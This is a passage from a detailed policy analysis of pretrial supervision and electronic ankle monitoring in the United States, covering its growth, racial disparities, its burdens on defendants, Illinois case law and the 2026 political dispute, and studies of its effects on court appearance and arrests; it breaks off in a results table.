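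It is debatable whether release on cash bail counts as going free, since these defendants went home without a monitor but only after they or their families had paid. In California, most people who post bail use a bond company, which typically keeps 10 percent of the bail amount, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). For people who would have made bail, the change meant accepting supervision instead of paying a fee. Some may have preferred that, but it still put more people under surveillance.

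The risk scores suggest the opposite. The most severe of the four recommendations in San Francisco's decision matrix is not to release the person. Among assessed cases, Skog and Lacoe found this recommendation for 66 percent of people on monitors, 70 percent of those in detention, and 34 percent of those the court released without a monitor. By this measure, people on monitors resemble those in jail much more than the others the court released, so it is plausible that judges would otherwise have detained a fair number of them. Still, 48 percent of assessed people released on bail had the same recommendation, so it often didn't lead to jail.

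Skog and Lacoe also found that before the pandemic, releases to supervision without a monitor were falling while releases with one were rising. Judges may have been moving people from lighter to heavier supervision. This would increase surveillance without adding anyone to the supervised population, and the method used here would not detect it.

### Los Angeles, California and the national count

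Los Angeles County courts put 24 people on electronic monitors before trial in 2015 and 1,284 in the first ten months of 2021, according to Virani's *Pretrial Electronic Monitoring in Los Angeles County 2015 through 2021*. Over the same period, the number of people on monitors after sentencing fell from 1,405 to 254. The combined total rose only slightly, from about 1,430 to 1,540, but most of the people monitored in 2021 were awaiting trial.

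Much of the increase came from a pilot program that began in June 2020. Judges could order ordinary supervision, with regular check-ins by phone, text or email, or add an ankle monitor. Virani found that judges chose the ankle monitor 65 percent of the time overall and 92 percent of the time at the Lancaster courthouse. They put monitors on 88 percent of the program's misdemeanor defendants but only 59 percent of those facing felonies. Domestic violence was the most common misdemeanor among them, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the least-restrictive rule, which the program's funding law required courts to follow.

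It isn't clear whether monitoring replaced jail in Los Angeles. The pretrial jail population rose from 5,418 to 6,020 during 2021 as monitoring grew, which Virani reads as a possible sign of net-widening. But jail bookings had fallen sharply early in the pandemic and were rising again, so the jail population might have grown even faster without monitoring.

Pretrial supervision is still growing in California outside Los Angeles. Courts there ordered monitoring in 50,938 cases in the year to June 2025, about 21 percent more than the year before, according to the Judicial Council of California. The council counts check-ins and drug tests as monitoring. About 7,000 of the roughly 33,200 cases open at a time involved electronic monitoring.

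Supervision also remains much more common for people held longer in jail before release. Only 4 percent of Californians released before trial within two days of booking were monitored, compared with about 25 percent of those released later. Most of the others released within two days signed a promise to appear or posted bail.

The best national estimate covers only electronic monitoring and includes people on probation and parole as well as people awaiting trial. Researchers at the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy group, gathered data from agencies in all 50 states and more than 500 counties. In Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler (2024), in *People on Electronic Monitoring*, they estimate that the criminal legal system was monitoring 150,700 adults in June 2021, up from 109,100 in June 2015. About two thirds of that growth came after June 2019. (Immigration authorities were monitoring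 another 103,900 people in 2021.)

State and local agencies in the Midwest had 65 of every 100,000 residents on monitors, compared with 19 in the Northeast. The jail and prison population fell between 2005 and 2021, but that doesn't establish that monitors replaced incarceration, since many other things changed too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many places don't use monitoring to reduce their jail populations, though they also found several that reduced both monitoring and jail populations.

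### The racial makeup of supervised populations

There is no national racial breakdown of people on monitors, so the evidence comes from individual court systems. The table gives the Black share of each supervised group alongside any available comparisons. A disparity can look large or small depending on the comparison group.

| Place and period | Who was counted | Black share | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
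| San Francisco, 2018–21 | Releases on electronic monitoring | 43% | 44% of detained cases, 37% of all charged cases, 6% of residents |
| Chicago, 2021 | People on electronic monitoring | 74% | 23% of residents |
| Los Angeles County, 2021 | People put on monitors before trial | 31% | 29% of people in jail, 9% of residents |
| New York State, 2020–21 | Cases released to supervision without a monitor | About 51% | 48% of cases that continued past the first hearing |
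| Federal courts, 2015–19 | Black and white defendants under supervision | 45% | No unsupervised group in the study |

San Francisco has the most complete data. Skog and Lacoe report the racial makeup of every type of release. Their figures imply that defendants were released on a monitor in about 19 percent of cases with Black defendants, 17 percent with Hispanic defendants and 13 percent with white defendants. White defendants were slightly more likely than Black defendants to get a court release without a monitor (36 percent versus 34 percent).

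The Chicago figures from Zhang and colleagues imply that a Black resident was more than nine times as likely as a non-Black resident to be on a monitor. In an earlier count, which the Equal Justice Initiative cites from The New York Times, Black people were 24 percent of Cook County's population and 67 percent of those on monitors. The pandemic and the end of money bail therefore did not create the disparity.

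In Los Angeles, people on monitors had nearly the same racial and ethnic makeup as people in jail. Latino people made up 53 percent of those on monitors and 54 percent of those in jail, and white people made up 12 percent of both. The Black share of people on monitors has stayed between 31 and 34 percent since 2018, when the program first had more than a few dozen people. Virani notes that this share has risen from 21 percent in 2015, but only 24 people were on monitors then, 5 of them Black. The gap between monitoring and jail was larger for Black women, who made up 39 percent of the women the pilot program put on monitors, compared with 34 percent of the women's jail population in 2020.

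Across New York State, by contrast, judges ordered supervision in 13 percent of cases with Black defendants and 11 percent of those with Latino or white defendants, according to Lu and Rempel's study of nearly 275,000 cases from 2020 and 2021 (*Federal Probation*, *Special Issue on Addressing Disparity in Community Corrections*, 2022). The study excluded cases in which a judge ordered a monitor, which are rare in New York City but common in its suburbs. The gap was wider for money bail and detention, which judges imposed on 25 percent of Black defendants and 21 percent of white defendants. About half of the people under supervision were Black, mainly because about half of the people facing charges were Black.

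The federal figures come from the study by Bechtel and colleagues in the same issue. The study included only people released under supervision, so it can't show whether Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be supervised. Black defendants would probably make up a larger share of people under supervision if fewer of them were in jail. A separate study cited in the issue found that federal courts detained 68 percent of Black defendants and 51 percent of white defendants before trial.

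In all of these places, Black people make up a much larger share of people under supervision than of residents. The gap is much smaller when the comparison is with people facing charges, and in New York it nearly disappears. The advocates' second premise, that supervision falls mostly on heavily policed groups, is well supported as a description of who is under supervision. Whether bail decisions add to the inequality that arrests have already produced is a separate question.

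### Why the groups differ

Only the New York study adjusts for other differences between defendants when comparing who gets supervision. It accounts for the charge, any other pending case, region, sex and age, but not past convictions. The figures for San Francisco, Chicago and Los Angeles are unadjusted. Bechtel and colleagues also make adjustments, but for a comparison of how often courts revoke people's release.

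In San Francisco, Black people made up about 6 percent of residents, 37 percent of charged cases and 43 percent of releases on monitors. Most of the disparity was therefore present by the time prosecutors filed charges, before a judge was involved. The comparison with residents is rough because some people arrested in the city live elsewhere, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to separate how often people offend from how often the police catch them. They used national surveys to estimate what share of offenses lead to arrest in each demographic group. If a group has 100 arrests for some offense and about one in ten offenses leads to arrest, the group committed roughly 1,000 offenses. They then added simulated unrecorded offenses to real arrest records from Harris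 County, Texas, and calculated risk scores from the public formulas.

Researchers compared Black and white people's scores on four risk measures that courts and prison services use, including the PSA's new-criminal-arrest score. Among people with similar arrest records, Black people scored higher by 0.5% to 2.8% of each scale. Among people with similar estimated offending, the gap was 4.5% to 11%. On a scale from 1 to 6 like the PSA's, the larger gap is about a quarter to half a point. Most people's recommendation wouldn't change, but those near a cutoff in the decision matrix could move from no supervision to monthly check-ins.

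The estimate is uncertain because the added offenses are simulated and the national arrest rates may not fit Harris County. But it illustrates how a risk tool can treat people with the same arrest record almost equally and still pass on inequality in policing.

Criminal records also affect supervision directly, through risk scores and what judges see. In San Francisco, people on monitors had a median of five earlier jail bookings, compared with one for people released by the court without a monitor. Most of those bookings never led to charges. The PSA doesn't count such bookings, but a judge may still notice a long list of arrests.

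The best evidence on how much criminal records matter comes from the federal system, although it concerns detention rather than supervision. Skeem, Montoya and Lowenkamp, also writing in Federal Probation, report that structural factors, such as pretrial policy's emphasis on criminal history, account for 79 percent of the racial gap in officers' recommendations to detain. Personal bias may explain some of the rest. This suggests that training officers to avoid bias would leave most of the gap in place. The 79 percent is still not necessarily fair, because unequal policing may have shaped the records.

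Federal risk scores also differ widely by race. Bechtel and colleagues found that 45 percent of supervised white defendants were in the lowest of the five risk categories, compared with 20 percent of Black defendants. Yet in each of the four higher categories, courts revoked release less often for Black defendants than for white defendants. In the middle category, the rates were 10 percent and 17 percent. The tool may therefore overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. If so, tying supervision to the score would subject Black defendants to closer supervision than their conduct warrants. But revocation also depends on how officers and judges respond to violations, so it is an imperfect measure of conduct.

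**Charges.** Black defendants tend to face charges that lead to stricter conditions. In New York City, violent felonies made up about 20 percent of cases with Black defendants and 12 percent of cases with white defendants. Across the state, judges released without conditions 80 percent of people charged with misdemeanors, but only 25 percent of those charged with violent felonies. Most violent felony defendants got money bail or detention rather than supervision, so differences in charges widen the racial gap in jail more than the gap in supervision. In the federal study, 17 percent of supervised Black defendants faced firearms charges, compared with 8 percent of supervised white defendants.

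In San Francisco, whether people were booked on a felony explains very little about who wore a monitor, though the type of felony may still have mattered. About 84 percent of people on monitors had a felony booking, as did 84 percent of those the court released without one.

San Francisco's judges often departed from the matrix, making both stricter and more lenient decisions than recommended. About one in five monitored cases with an assessment had a recommendation of minimum supervision or less, and a third of the people released without a monitor had a recommendation against any release. These totals don't show whether judges used their discretion differently for Black and white defendants.

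In New York's adjusted figures, the odds of unconditional release rather than supervision for people charged with misdemeanors were about 14 percent lower for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. The odds were about 17 percent lower for violent felonies, and there was practically no difference for nonviolent felonies. Latino defendants charged with misdemeanors were more likely than white defendants to get unconditional release rather than supervision.

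Part of the gap for Black defendants could come from bias. It could also come from differences in past convictions or missed court dates, which Lu and Rempel's data did not include. Local practice also affects the gap. In the New York City suburbs, judges unconditionally released 80 percent of white misdemeanor defendants and 70 percent of Black ones. In the city and upstate, the gap was only 3 percentage points.

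A group whose cases last longer will make up a larger share of the supervised population on any given day, even if judges treat everyone alike. If a court puts 100 Black and 100 white defendants under supervision each month, and Black defendants' cases take six months while white defendants' take four, the court will be supervising 600 Black and 400 white people at a time.

This could affect the Chicago figure, which is a share of the people on monitors, not of the people judges put on them. It can't explain the figures from San Francisco or Los Angeles, where researchers counted people as they entered the program. Time on a monitor varies widely. In San Francisco, the median was 33 days but the average was 72, because a minority of people stayed on much longer. In Los Angeles, more than a third of the people who began pretrial monitoring in 2020 spent over six months on it.

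## What does supervision impose on people awaiting trial, and how does the law limit it?

The harm of a day on a monitor, which the earlier calculation called *m*, depends on how much the monitoring restricts a person. Some defendants only have to be home by 7 p.m., while others have needed permission to take out the trash. Most of the evidence concerns people who wore ankle monitors. Researchers know much less about people who only report by phone or in person, whose burden is presumably far lighter.

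### Living on a monitor

*Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a working paper by Sandra Susan Smith and Cierra Robson, is based on their team's interviews with 66 people in San Francisco whom courts had ordered to wear monitors before trial. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the participants were 37 years old and had 1.3 children on average, and 49 percent had jobs. More than 40 percent were Black, close to the Black share of all the city's releases onto monitors.

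In a smaller Chicago study for the court-reform group Chicago Appleseed, Segal, Leito and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who had worn monitors before trial, four defense lawyers, and four advocates or service providers. Such interviews can show how monitors cause harm, but not how common each harm is.

The time people must spend at home varies even within one county. The Cook County sheriff's program, which is closing, usually confined people to their homes 24 hours a day, apart from approved trips. The chief judge's program more often sets a curfew, such as 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. Before Illinois changed its rules in 2021, one person in the sheriff's program waited three months for permission to buy groceries. Another was allowed to take out the trash on some days but not others, depending on who answered the phone.

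Confinement also creates work for friends and family, who did the shopping and laundry for several people in Chicago. People without help could go months without groceries or medication. In San Francisco, participants' households averaged fewer than two people, so many probably had nobody at home to run errands. Relatives can also lose help, because a parent confined to the house can't walk a child to school.

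Medical care is hardest to get in an emergency. Segal and colleagues write that people often can't get permission quickly enough and have to break the rules to see a doctor. They may then be arrested for leaving home.

**Work.** The monitors made it harder for Smith and Robson's participants to find or keep jobs, partly because employers and others assumed the participants were convicted criminals. In Chicago, one defense lawyer's client lost his job after two years with the same employer because the sheriff's office suddenly refused to approve his schedule. A warehouse worker was fired because his monitor kept losing its signal indoors and he had to leave the production line every day to restore it. Neither study gives a rate of job loss. The rate that advocates often quote appears to be based on people already convicted, so it may not hold for people awaiting trial.

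The shame of wearing a monitor can keep people at home even when the rules allow them out. One person in Chicago won the right to go out twice a week but no longer wanted to because of the stigma. Segal and colleagues also cite a survey in which 88 percent of respondents said an ankle monitor had harmed their mental health and 97 percent reported social isolation. A law school's immigration clinic ran that survey for a report on immigration monitoring. The respondents may have feared deportation as well as jail, so the percentages can't be applied to people on bail.

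Smith concludes that her findings contradict the idea that monitors burden defendants less than jail does. The findings do show that monitors burden defendants, but everyone in the study was on one, so it can't establish that jail would have burdened them less. Participants who had unstable housing or used drugs found the program's rules especially hard to follow, and jail might have harmed them even more.

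### Fees, time and location data

Many agencies charge people for the monitors they wear, and daily fees add up because cases are slow. In Cook County, the median felony case that went to trial between January 2023 and October 2024 had lasted 22 months. A fee of $10 a day for 22 months would total about $6,700. A county that tried to recover its full costs might have to charge more. Cook County budgeted almost $35 million in 2025 to monitor about 3,700 pretrial defendants and some people on probation, or up to $26 per person per day.

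Slow cases also make the other burdens heavier. Cases that go to trial tend to take longer than others. Not everyone wears a monitor throughout, but a person who can bear two months of home confinement may not be able to bear two years. According to Segal and colleagues, this regularly pushes defendants to accept plea deals to avoid the wait.

A GPS monitor also records everywhere its wearer goes, and some devices can record sound. If police can search the location records without a warrant, they can check which wearers were near a crime scene, including people a court was monitoring only to make sure they came to hearings. Black defendants make up a large share of people on monitors in several big counties, so police there would have far more location data on Black residents than on others.

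The Constitution limits this kind of tracking, but it is unclear how far. In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that attaching a tracking device to someone's body without consent is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The case concerned a convicted sex offender, and the court didn't decide when such a search is reasonable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation proposes requiring police to get a warrant before they look up a defendant's movements, which would settle the question for those searches.

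### From a late bus to jail

Breaking a rule of supervision without committing a new crime is called a technical violation. Suppose Dana's judge gives her a monitor and a 7 p.m. curfew, and her bus home from work is late. At 7 p.m. her device is out of range of its base station, so it sends an alert. Staff then have to work out whether Dana is missing or the equipment is faulty. A University of Chicago lab that studied the sheriff's program classified over 80 percent of the program's alerts in 2021 as false positives.

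If staff can't explain the alert, they may call Dana or send officers to her home, then report a violation to the court. A flat battery can lead to the same response, because staff no longer know where she is. The prosecutor can ask the judge to penalize her, and the judge may issue a warrant for her arrest, particularly if she misses the hearing. At the hearing, the judge might excuse the lateness, tighten her conditions or send her to jail. If the court revokes her release, it can hold her until trial.

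An Illinois court released Geoffrey Seymore on a monitor while he faced four felony methamphetamine-related charges, and he broke his conditions the next day, according to Lawson (2025), in *Quick Takes on Illinois Supreme Court Opinion Issued Thursday, December 4, 2025*. Prosecutors petitioned for sanctions, and the court jailed him for 30 days. People serving jail sentences can earn time off for good behavior, but the Illinois State Bar Association's *People v. Seymore* (2025) reports that the state's supreme court denied him this credit because the 30 days were not a sentence.

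In Los Angeles, technical violations accounted for 94 percent of rearrests among people on pretrial monitors, according to an analysis by Virani that Segal and colleagues cite. This suggests that monitoring itself creates most of the grounds for arresting people on monitors. The figure covers only people who were rearrested, so it doesn't mean that most people on monitors went back to jail. It also combines minor violations, such as getting home late, with serious ones, such as cutting off the monitor and disappearing.

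### Race and revocation

If officers punish violations more often when the person is Black, equal supervision would still impose unequal burdens. Segal and colleagues refer to research in New York in which staff were more likely to cite Black and Latino people for breaking rules, but that research covered people on parole, who had already been convicted. The federal pretrial study by Bechtel and colleagues, in Federal Probation, suggests the opposite pattern.

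Among 65,558 people whom federal courts released under supervision between 2015 and 2019, courts later revoked release for 9.23 percent of white defendants and 8.92 percent of Black defendants, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Those rates are nearly equal even though Black defendants had higher risk scores on average. If courts had revoked release for Black defendants as often as for white defendants in the same risk category, the rate for Black defendants would have been about 15 percent. Bechtel and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, charge, the officer's recommendation and the terms of supervision. After these adjustments, Black defendants were 0.61 times as likely as white defendants to have their release revoked. (The article's discussion section says there was still no difference after adjustment, but its regression results clearly show one.)

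This is evidence that federal courts don't enforce supervision more harshly against Black defendants, but it isn't conclusive. If the risk tool overstates Black defendants' risk, adjusting for its scores would make courts look more lenient toward them than they were. The study also doesn't separate technical violations from new arrests, so unequal treatment of minor violations could go unnoticed.

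Neither the number of supervision conditions nor location monitoring had a clear association with revocation after adjustment. But defendants with drug testing and treatment conditions were 26 percent more likely to have their release revoked. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that a failed test gives officers concrete proof of a violation. If so, closer supervision can send more people to jail because officers catch more violations, even if defendants' behavior doesn't change.

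### What Illinois law guarantees

Illinois has some of the most detailed limits on pretrial monitoring, and they matter more as supervision there grows, a trend Olson and colleagues documented. The state sets a high bar for ordering a monitor, and the Pretrial Fairness Act and a 2022 amendment set rules for what happens after one is ordered. The right-hand column of the table shows what Segal and colleagues found in Cook County.

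| Protection | Rule | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time outside the home | Permission to leave on at least two days a week | Basic errands became possible, but extra time was still hard to get in the sheriff's program |
| Regular review | Judges must reconsider the monitor every 60 days | Judges did not hold these reviews systematically |
| Escape charges | Prosecutors must allege that the person left on purpose to evade prosecution | Prosecutors filed far fewer charges |
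| Sentence credit | Restrictive home confinement counts toward a later sentence | Judges gave credit more often, but not consistently |

The movement rule took effect in July 2021, and the 2022 amendment required each period outside to be of reasonable length. The sheriff's office adopted a default of two eight-hour periods a week, which judges could change, according to Capitol Fax's *Sheriff Dart accused of lying again about electronic monitoring* (2025). A person with no other permission to leave would still be at home for 152 of the 168 hours in a week.

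Even this limited guarantee made a noticeable difference. A service provider told Segal and colleagues that people were thrilled to walk their children to school two days a week, and a public defender said clients called less often for help with errands. The guarantee did less for people with full-time jobs, who still needed separate approval. There were also disputes about what counted as leaving home. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *Chicago Tribune Calls to Repeal Human Rights Protections* (2026) reports that even after the reform, the sheriff's office held that a resident needed permission to check the mail in an apartment building's foyer and risked a violation without it.

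The 60-day review might reduce the total burden more than any other protection, because it could shorten the time people spend on monitors. If a judge finds at a review that a milder condition would work, the monitor must come off. But reviews only help if judges hold them, so Segal and colleagues recommend mandatory reviews every 30 days and a limit on how long someone can be monitored.

### The *Stafford* ruling

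The state's highest court considered the credit rule in a case from Kendall County, outside Chicago. Prosecutors charged Randall Stafford with aggravated domestic battery in 2020, and the trial court released him on bond with a GPS monitor. He generally had to stay home, but he could get permission to go to court, see his lawyer or a doctor, attend counseling and job interviews, and shop for groceries each week with his mother.

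The court later convicted Stafford and sentenced him to six years in prison. The trial judge gave him credit for 131 days he had spent in jail but none for roughly 629 days on the monitor. An appellate court upheld that decision in August 2025 (Illinois State Bar Association, *People v. Stafford*, 2025), but the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed it on November 19, 2026 (Hecke, *Electronic monitoring counts toward prison sentence*, 2026). Stafford will now get credit for about 760 days, a little over two years.

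The court reasoned that legislators had widened the definition of home detention, so confinement can qualify even if the person is allowed to leave for work or errands. Curfews of at least 12 hours a day qualify, which should include the 7-to-7 curfew common in Cook County. The justices also rejected the state's argument that Stafford's confinement didn't count because a judge, rather than a supervising agency, had set its terms. They noted that judges generally set release conditions and agencies enforce them.

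The law is less clear about shorter curfews. The statute gives 12-hour curfews as an example of restrictions that earn credit, so a judge could also credit a 10-hour curfew. Before the ruling, some judges gave no credit for curfews under 12 hours, which Chicago Appleseed says undermines the law's purpose.

For someone who goes to prison, a day at home on a monitor earns as much credit as a day in jail, which in effect sets *m* at 1. That may be generous to a person who left home every day for work. But the credit only shortens a sentence, so it does nothing for people who are never convicted, such as someone who spends 629 days on a monitor before prosecutors drop the charges. About half of the detention-eligible cases in Cook County end without a conviction.

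### The 2026 fight over the rules

Eileen O'Neill Burke, the Cook County State's Attorney and the county's chief prosecutor, wants the legislature to tighten the rules on monitoring, as she argued in an August 2026 Chicago Tribune op-ed excerpted in her office's *ICYMI*. She accepts that courts should jail people because they are dangerous and not because they are poor. But she objects that judges now use monitors to "split the difference" between detention and release, even for people charged with serious violence.

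Burke wrote that on August 7, the people on monitors included 79 charged with murder or attempted murder and 154 charged with sex crimes. More than 327 of the over 2,900 people on monitors, about 11 percent, were missing. She also argues that staff can't effectively oversee thousands of people with different schedules.

The Coalition to End Money Bond replied in *State's Attorney Burke Uses Fear & Misinformation* that Burke would let the charge alone decide who goes free, ignoring the facts of each case and the presumption of innocence. In its view, judges who choose monitoring have heard the evidence and found that the person isn't too dangerous to release. It also disputes her claim that people go "unmonitored" during their hours outside, because GPS devices keep tracking them. That is true of GPS, but the probation department has also used radio-frequency devices, which can only detect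 whether the wearer is home.

The dispute intensified after October 8, when a man stabbed Julian Mobley, a Chicago Transit Authority janitor, to death at a train station. The accused, Chevazz Campbell, was wearing an ankle monitor. Prosecutors had tried at least four times to revoke his probation over alleged curfew violations, according to *CTA worker's killer was on ankle monitor despite repeated violations, prosecutors say* (Hecke, 2026). Burke and the president of a transit workers' union said in a joint statement that there was no effective monitoring or "proactive enforcement when someone is unaccounted for," and called for a permanent legislative solution.

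The Coalition to End Money Bond answered in *State's Attorney Burke Obscures the Facts to Attack Pretrial Release* (2026) that the case had nothing to do with bail. Campbell was on a monitor as a condition of probation for retail theft, under a plea agreement with prosecutors. The probation department had reported each violation to the court, which had issued a warrant when he missed a hearing.

The Coalition is right that Campbell was not on pretrial monitoring, so limiting such monitoring to nonviolent charges, as it says Burke proposes, would not have affected him. But Burke's point about enforcement still holds, because even on the Coalition's account, officials knew about repeated violations and a missed hearing, and Campbell was still free. Pretrial monitoring could have the same weakness, particularly if the same department handles both kinds.

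Another killing, of a Chicago police officer, bears more directly on bail. WHMI reported that the head of the police union blamed the end of cash bail for the accused man's release, while Governor JB Pritzker, who championed the reform, blamed the judge. Burke again called monitoring "broken."

The Coalition often cites the broader figure that 94 percent of people released in Cook County since the law took effect have not faced a new charge for a violent crime or other offense against a person. A list of killings can't show how well monitoring works, and neither can this figure, because it covers everyone released, not just people on monitors.

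Burke and the Coalition agree that judges put too many people on monitors. Burke wants more of those charged with violence jailed instead, while the Coalition wants more people released without a monitor. Ending the use of monitors for violent charges could well put more people in jail, as Burke wants, because an Illinois judge can order detention only if no release condition could deal with the risk. That is easier to show when the strictest condition is unavailable.

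In August 2026, an appellate court ruled that Illinois's electronic monitoring law does not bar pretrial release for a person charged with murder, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *People v. Franklin* (2026). The legislature would have to add such a bar. It could also undo the *Stafford* ruling, since the court was interpreting a statute. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4103* (2025), introduced more than a year before the ruling, would delete the credit for home detention.

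As of late November 2026, there was no report that lawmakers had changed any of these rules. They had three working days left in the year, according to Crawford, Wheeler and Gorner (2026) in *State Week*. If the bill doesn't pass before a new General Assembly convenes in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

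## Does supervision improve court appearance or public safety?

Supervision is easier to defend, despite its burdens, if it gets people to court or prevents crime. Ankle monitors reduced missed court dates compared with release without monitoring in the strongest study of them, but also led to more new cases for breaking release conditions. Researchers have found no clear benefit from requiring more check-ins or from holding them in person. Text-message reminders, which restrict nobody, cut arrest warrants for missed court dates by about a fifth in a randomized trial.

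### Why success rates mislead

Judges tend to supervise people they consider risky, so supervised people can do worse than others even when supervision helps. Suppose a county supervises 100 people who would each have a 40 percent chance of missing court without supervision, and releases 100 others without conditions, whose chance is 10 percent. Supervision lowers the first group's risk to 30 percent, so about ten more of them come to court. They still miss court three times as often as the second group, so a simple comparison of the two groups could make supervision look harmful.

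Defendants released with monitors can face very different charges from those released without them. Anderson, Valentine and Holman (2023) report in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Pretrial Special Conditions* that in one large western metropolitan area, 65 percent of released defendants on monitors faced a violent charge, compared with 15 percent of those without monitors.

Selection can also make a program look better than it is. The Center for Court Innovation (2021) reported that 87 percent of participants in New York City's supervised release program had no new felony arrest. But until 2020 the program turned away defendants at high risk of a new felony arrest, so the figure partly reflects whom the program accepted.

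The answer also depends on what supervision replaces. People in jail rarely miss court and can't commit crimes in the community. Supervision will therefore usually look worse than jail on both measures, even if it looks better than unconditional release.

Valentine and Picard (2023), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Varying Intensities of Pretrial Supervision*, compared defendants just above and just below a risk-score cutoff in a rural western county. The county recommended closer supervision for those above it. Among people the county released, the shares who made all their court dates differed by only about 2 percentage points, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Among all defendants, the shares were 78 percent above the cutoff and 68 percent below it, but the county had also kept more of the higher scorers in jail, so the larger gap can't be attributed to supervision alone.

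### Ankle monitors

Chance largely determined which judge a defendant faced in Cook County's bond court. *Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Rivera, 2022) used this to estimate the effect of electronic monitoring.

Suppose Judge A puts 30 of every 100 defendants on monitors and Judge B puts 20 on monitors, and both release the rest without them. Defendants are assigned to the judges at random, so the two groups should be alike, and any difference in outcomes should come from the ten extra people Judge A monitors. If 18 of every 100 defendants miss court under Judge A and 19 do under Judge B, then monitoring ten more people kept one of them from missing court.

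Real judges also differ in how many people they jail, which would distort this calculation. Rivera therefore used a statistical model that ranks release, monitoring and jail from least to most severe, and estimated the effect of monitoring compared with release and with jail.

Rivera found that, compared with release, monitoring reduced missed court dates and new cases for low-level crimes but increased new cases for bond violations (breaches of release conditions). Compared with jail, monitoring led to more low-level misconduct before trial. But it also led to better results in defendants' court cases and less harm from later crime, with each offense weighted by its cost to society.

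Rivera concludes that monitoring is probably an adequate substitute for jail but may not prevent enough serious crime to justify using it instead of release. The case for monitoring is weakest for the defendants judges are most likely to release anyway. These findings support the advocates over the defenders of monitoring, except when it replaces jail.

The method is most informative about defendants judges disagree about, and much less informative about those nearly all judges would jail or nearly all would release. The study also predates the end of money bail in Illinois, which changed whom judges can jail.

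Anderson and colleagues at the nonprofit research organization MDRC used a weaker method in two large metropolitan areas, one in the West and one in the South. They matched each person on a monitor with someone who had a similar charge, age, race and risk score but no monitor. They followed the resulting 3,547 pairs for six months after arrest.

Monitors made no difference to court appearance. About 87 percent of monitored defendants attended all their court dates, compared with 86 percent of those without monitors. This result comes only from the western area, where most people without monitors still had to report to staff, so it mainly shows the effect of adding a monitor to ordinary supervision. Rivera compared monitoring with release, which may be why the Cook County results were more favorable.

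Within six months, police had arrested 33 percent of the people on monitors and 24 percent of those without. The gap barely changed when the researchers varied their matching rules, but this doesn't rule out hidden differences between the groups. For example, a judge may order a monitor because of something said in court that isn't in the data. In the western area, the researchers found matches for only 1,140 of 1,918 monitored defendants, and the matched defendants were less likely to face violent charges than the full group. The researchers call their findings exploratory and warn against treating them as proof of cause and effect.

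### Arrests that monitoring itself produces

Electronic monitoring can raise arrest rates even if the people wearing monitors commit no more crimes. Police can arrest them for technical violations and can use location records to solve crimes that would otherwise have gone unsolved.

Monitoring can increase arrests even when it reduces crime. Suppose that 20 of every 100 defendants without monitors commit a crime and police catch half of them, for 10 arrests. Monitors deter some people, so only 15 of every 100 wearers commit a crime, but police catch 12 of them and arrest another 5 wearers for breaking the rules. The monitored group has 17 arrests rather than 10, although a quarter fewer of its members commit crimes.

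Anderson and colleagues say their data can't show whether closer watching, rule violations or hidden differences between the groups explain the extra arrests. MDRC's *Rethinking Pretrial Release*, a later summary of the same research, attributes them "probably" to closer watching. The matched data don't justify that added confidence, but Rivera's results make the explanation more plausible, since monitoring in Cook County increased cases for bond violations while reducing cases for low-level crime.

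A county that counts every arrest as a new crime could wrongly conclude that electronic monitoring makes the public less safe, or that the people being monitored are dangerous.

Anderson and colleagues also studied drug and alcohol testing, comparing 14,660 tested defendants with the same number of similar untested defendants. About 77 percent of each group made all their court dates, and about 76 percent avoided a new arrest. Tested defendants were arrested again less often in two of the four areas and more often in the other two. One of the areas where they were arrested more often tested a larger share of its defendants than any other area in the study.

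### More check-ins, and in-person ones

Many courts require more supervision meetings for people with higher risk scores. Valentine and Picard tested this practice in a rural county and a western metropolitan area, using cases from January 2017 to June 2019.

Both places scored defendants from 0 to 82 and changed the recommended supervision at fixed cutoffs. For some charges, the recommendation was light supervision at a score of 50 and a monthly meeting at 51. People with those two scores have nearly the same risk, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff would be evidence that the extra supervision had an effect. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

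The table shows the results for people whom the courts released. In each pair of figures, the lighter option comes first.

| Lighter recommendation | Heavier recommendation | Made all court dates | No arrest in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision or reminders | Reminders, and a check-in after each hearing | 67.3% vs. 66.2% | 80.8% vs. 83.0% |
| Reminders, and a check-in after each hearing | The same, plus one in-person meeting a month | 65.5% vs. 65.5% | 67.3% vs. 67.9% |
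| One in-person meeting a month | Three in-person meetings a month | 59.2% vs. 61.5% | 47.6% vs. 52.1% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Valentine and Picard conclude that the lighter option worked as well in each comparison. The data support that conclusion better for some rows than for others.

The comparison with no supervision is a weak test because judges often did not follow the matrix's recommendations. They supervised 59 percent of the people whose recommendation was no supervision, compared with 87 percent of those just over the cutoff. Crossing the cutoff therefore put only about 28 more people in every 100 under supervision. Even if supervision cut those additional people's risk of missing court by 10 percentage points, the overall difference would be less than 3 points. The published significance tests imply a margin of error of about 6 points, so the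 study could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

Take-up was much better in the comparison of one monthly meeting with three. More than 80 percent of each group got the recommended level of supervision, because staff in the rural county set it directly from the matrix. But the county is small and the margin of error is about 8 points, so three meetings a month could still be moderately better than one.

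The comparison in the middle row is closest to the question Dana's judge faces. Both groups were supposed to get court reminders, so it tests what a monthly meeting adds. The researchers detected no effect from the meetings, although about a third of the group recommended for lighter supervision got monthly meetings anyway.

Skemer and Brennan (2024), in *Comparing Pretrial Supervision Modes*, ran a randomized trial in Queens, New York City, to test whether check-ins need to happen in person. Between March and October 2022, they assigned 854 people either to phone and video check-ins or to a mix of remote and in-person ones. Both groups had roughly 14 contacts over six months. Random assignment makes this the most reliable of the supervision studies because it leaves little room for hidden differences between the groups.

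| Outcome after six months | Remote | Partly in person | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warrant, usually for missing court | 87.7% | 86.7% | 1.0 (−3.3 to 5.4) |
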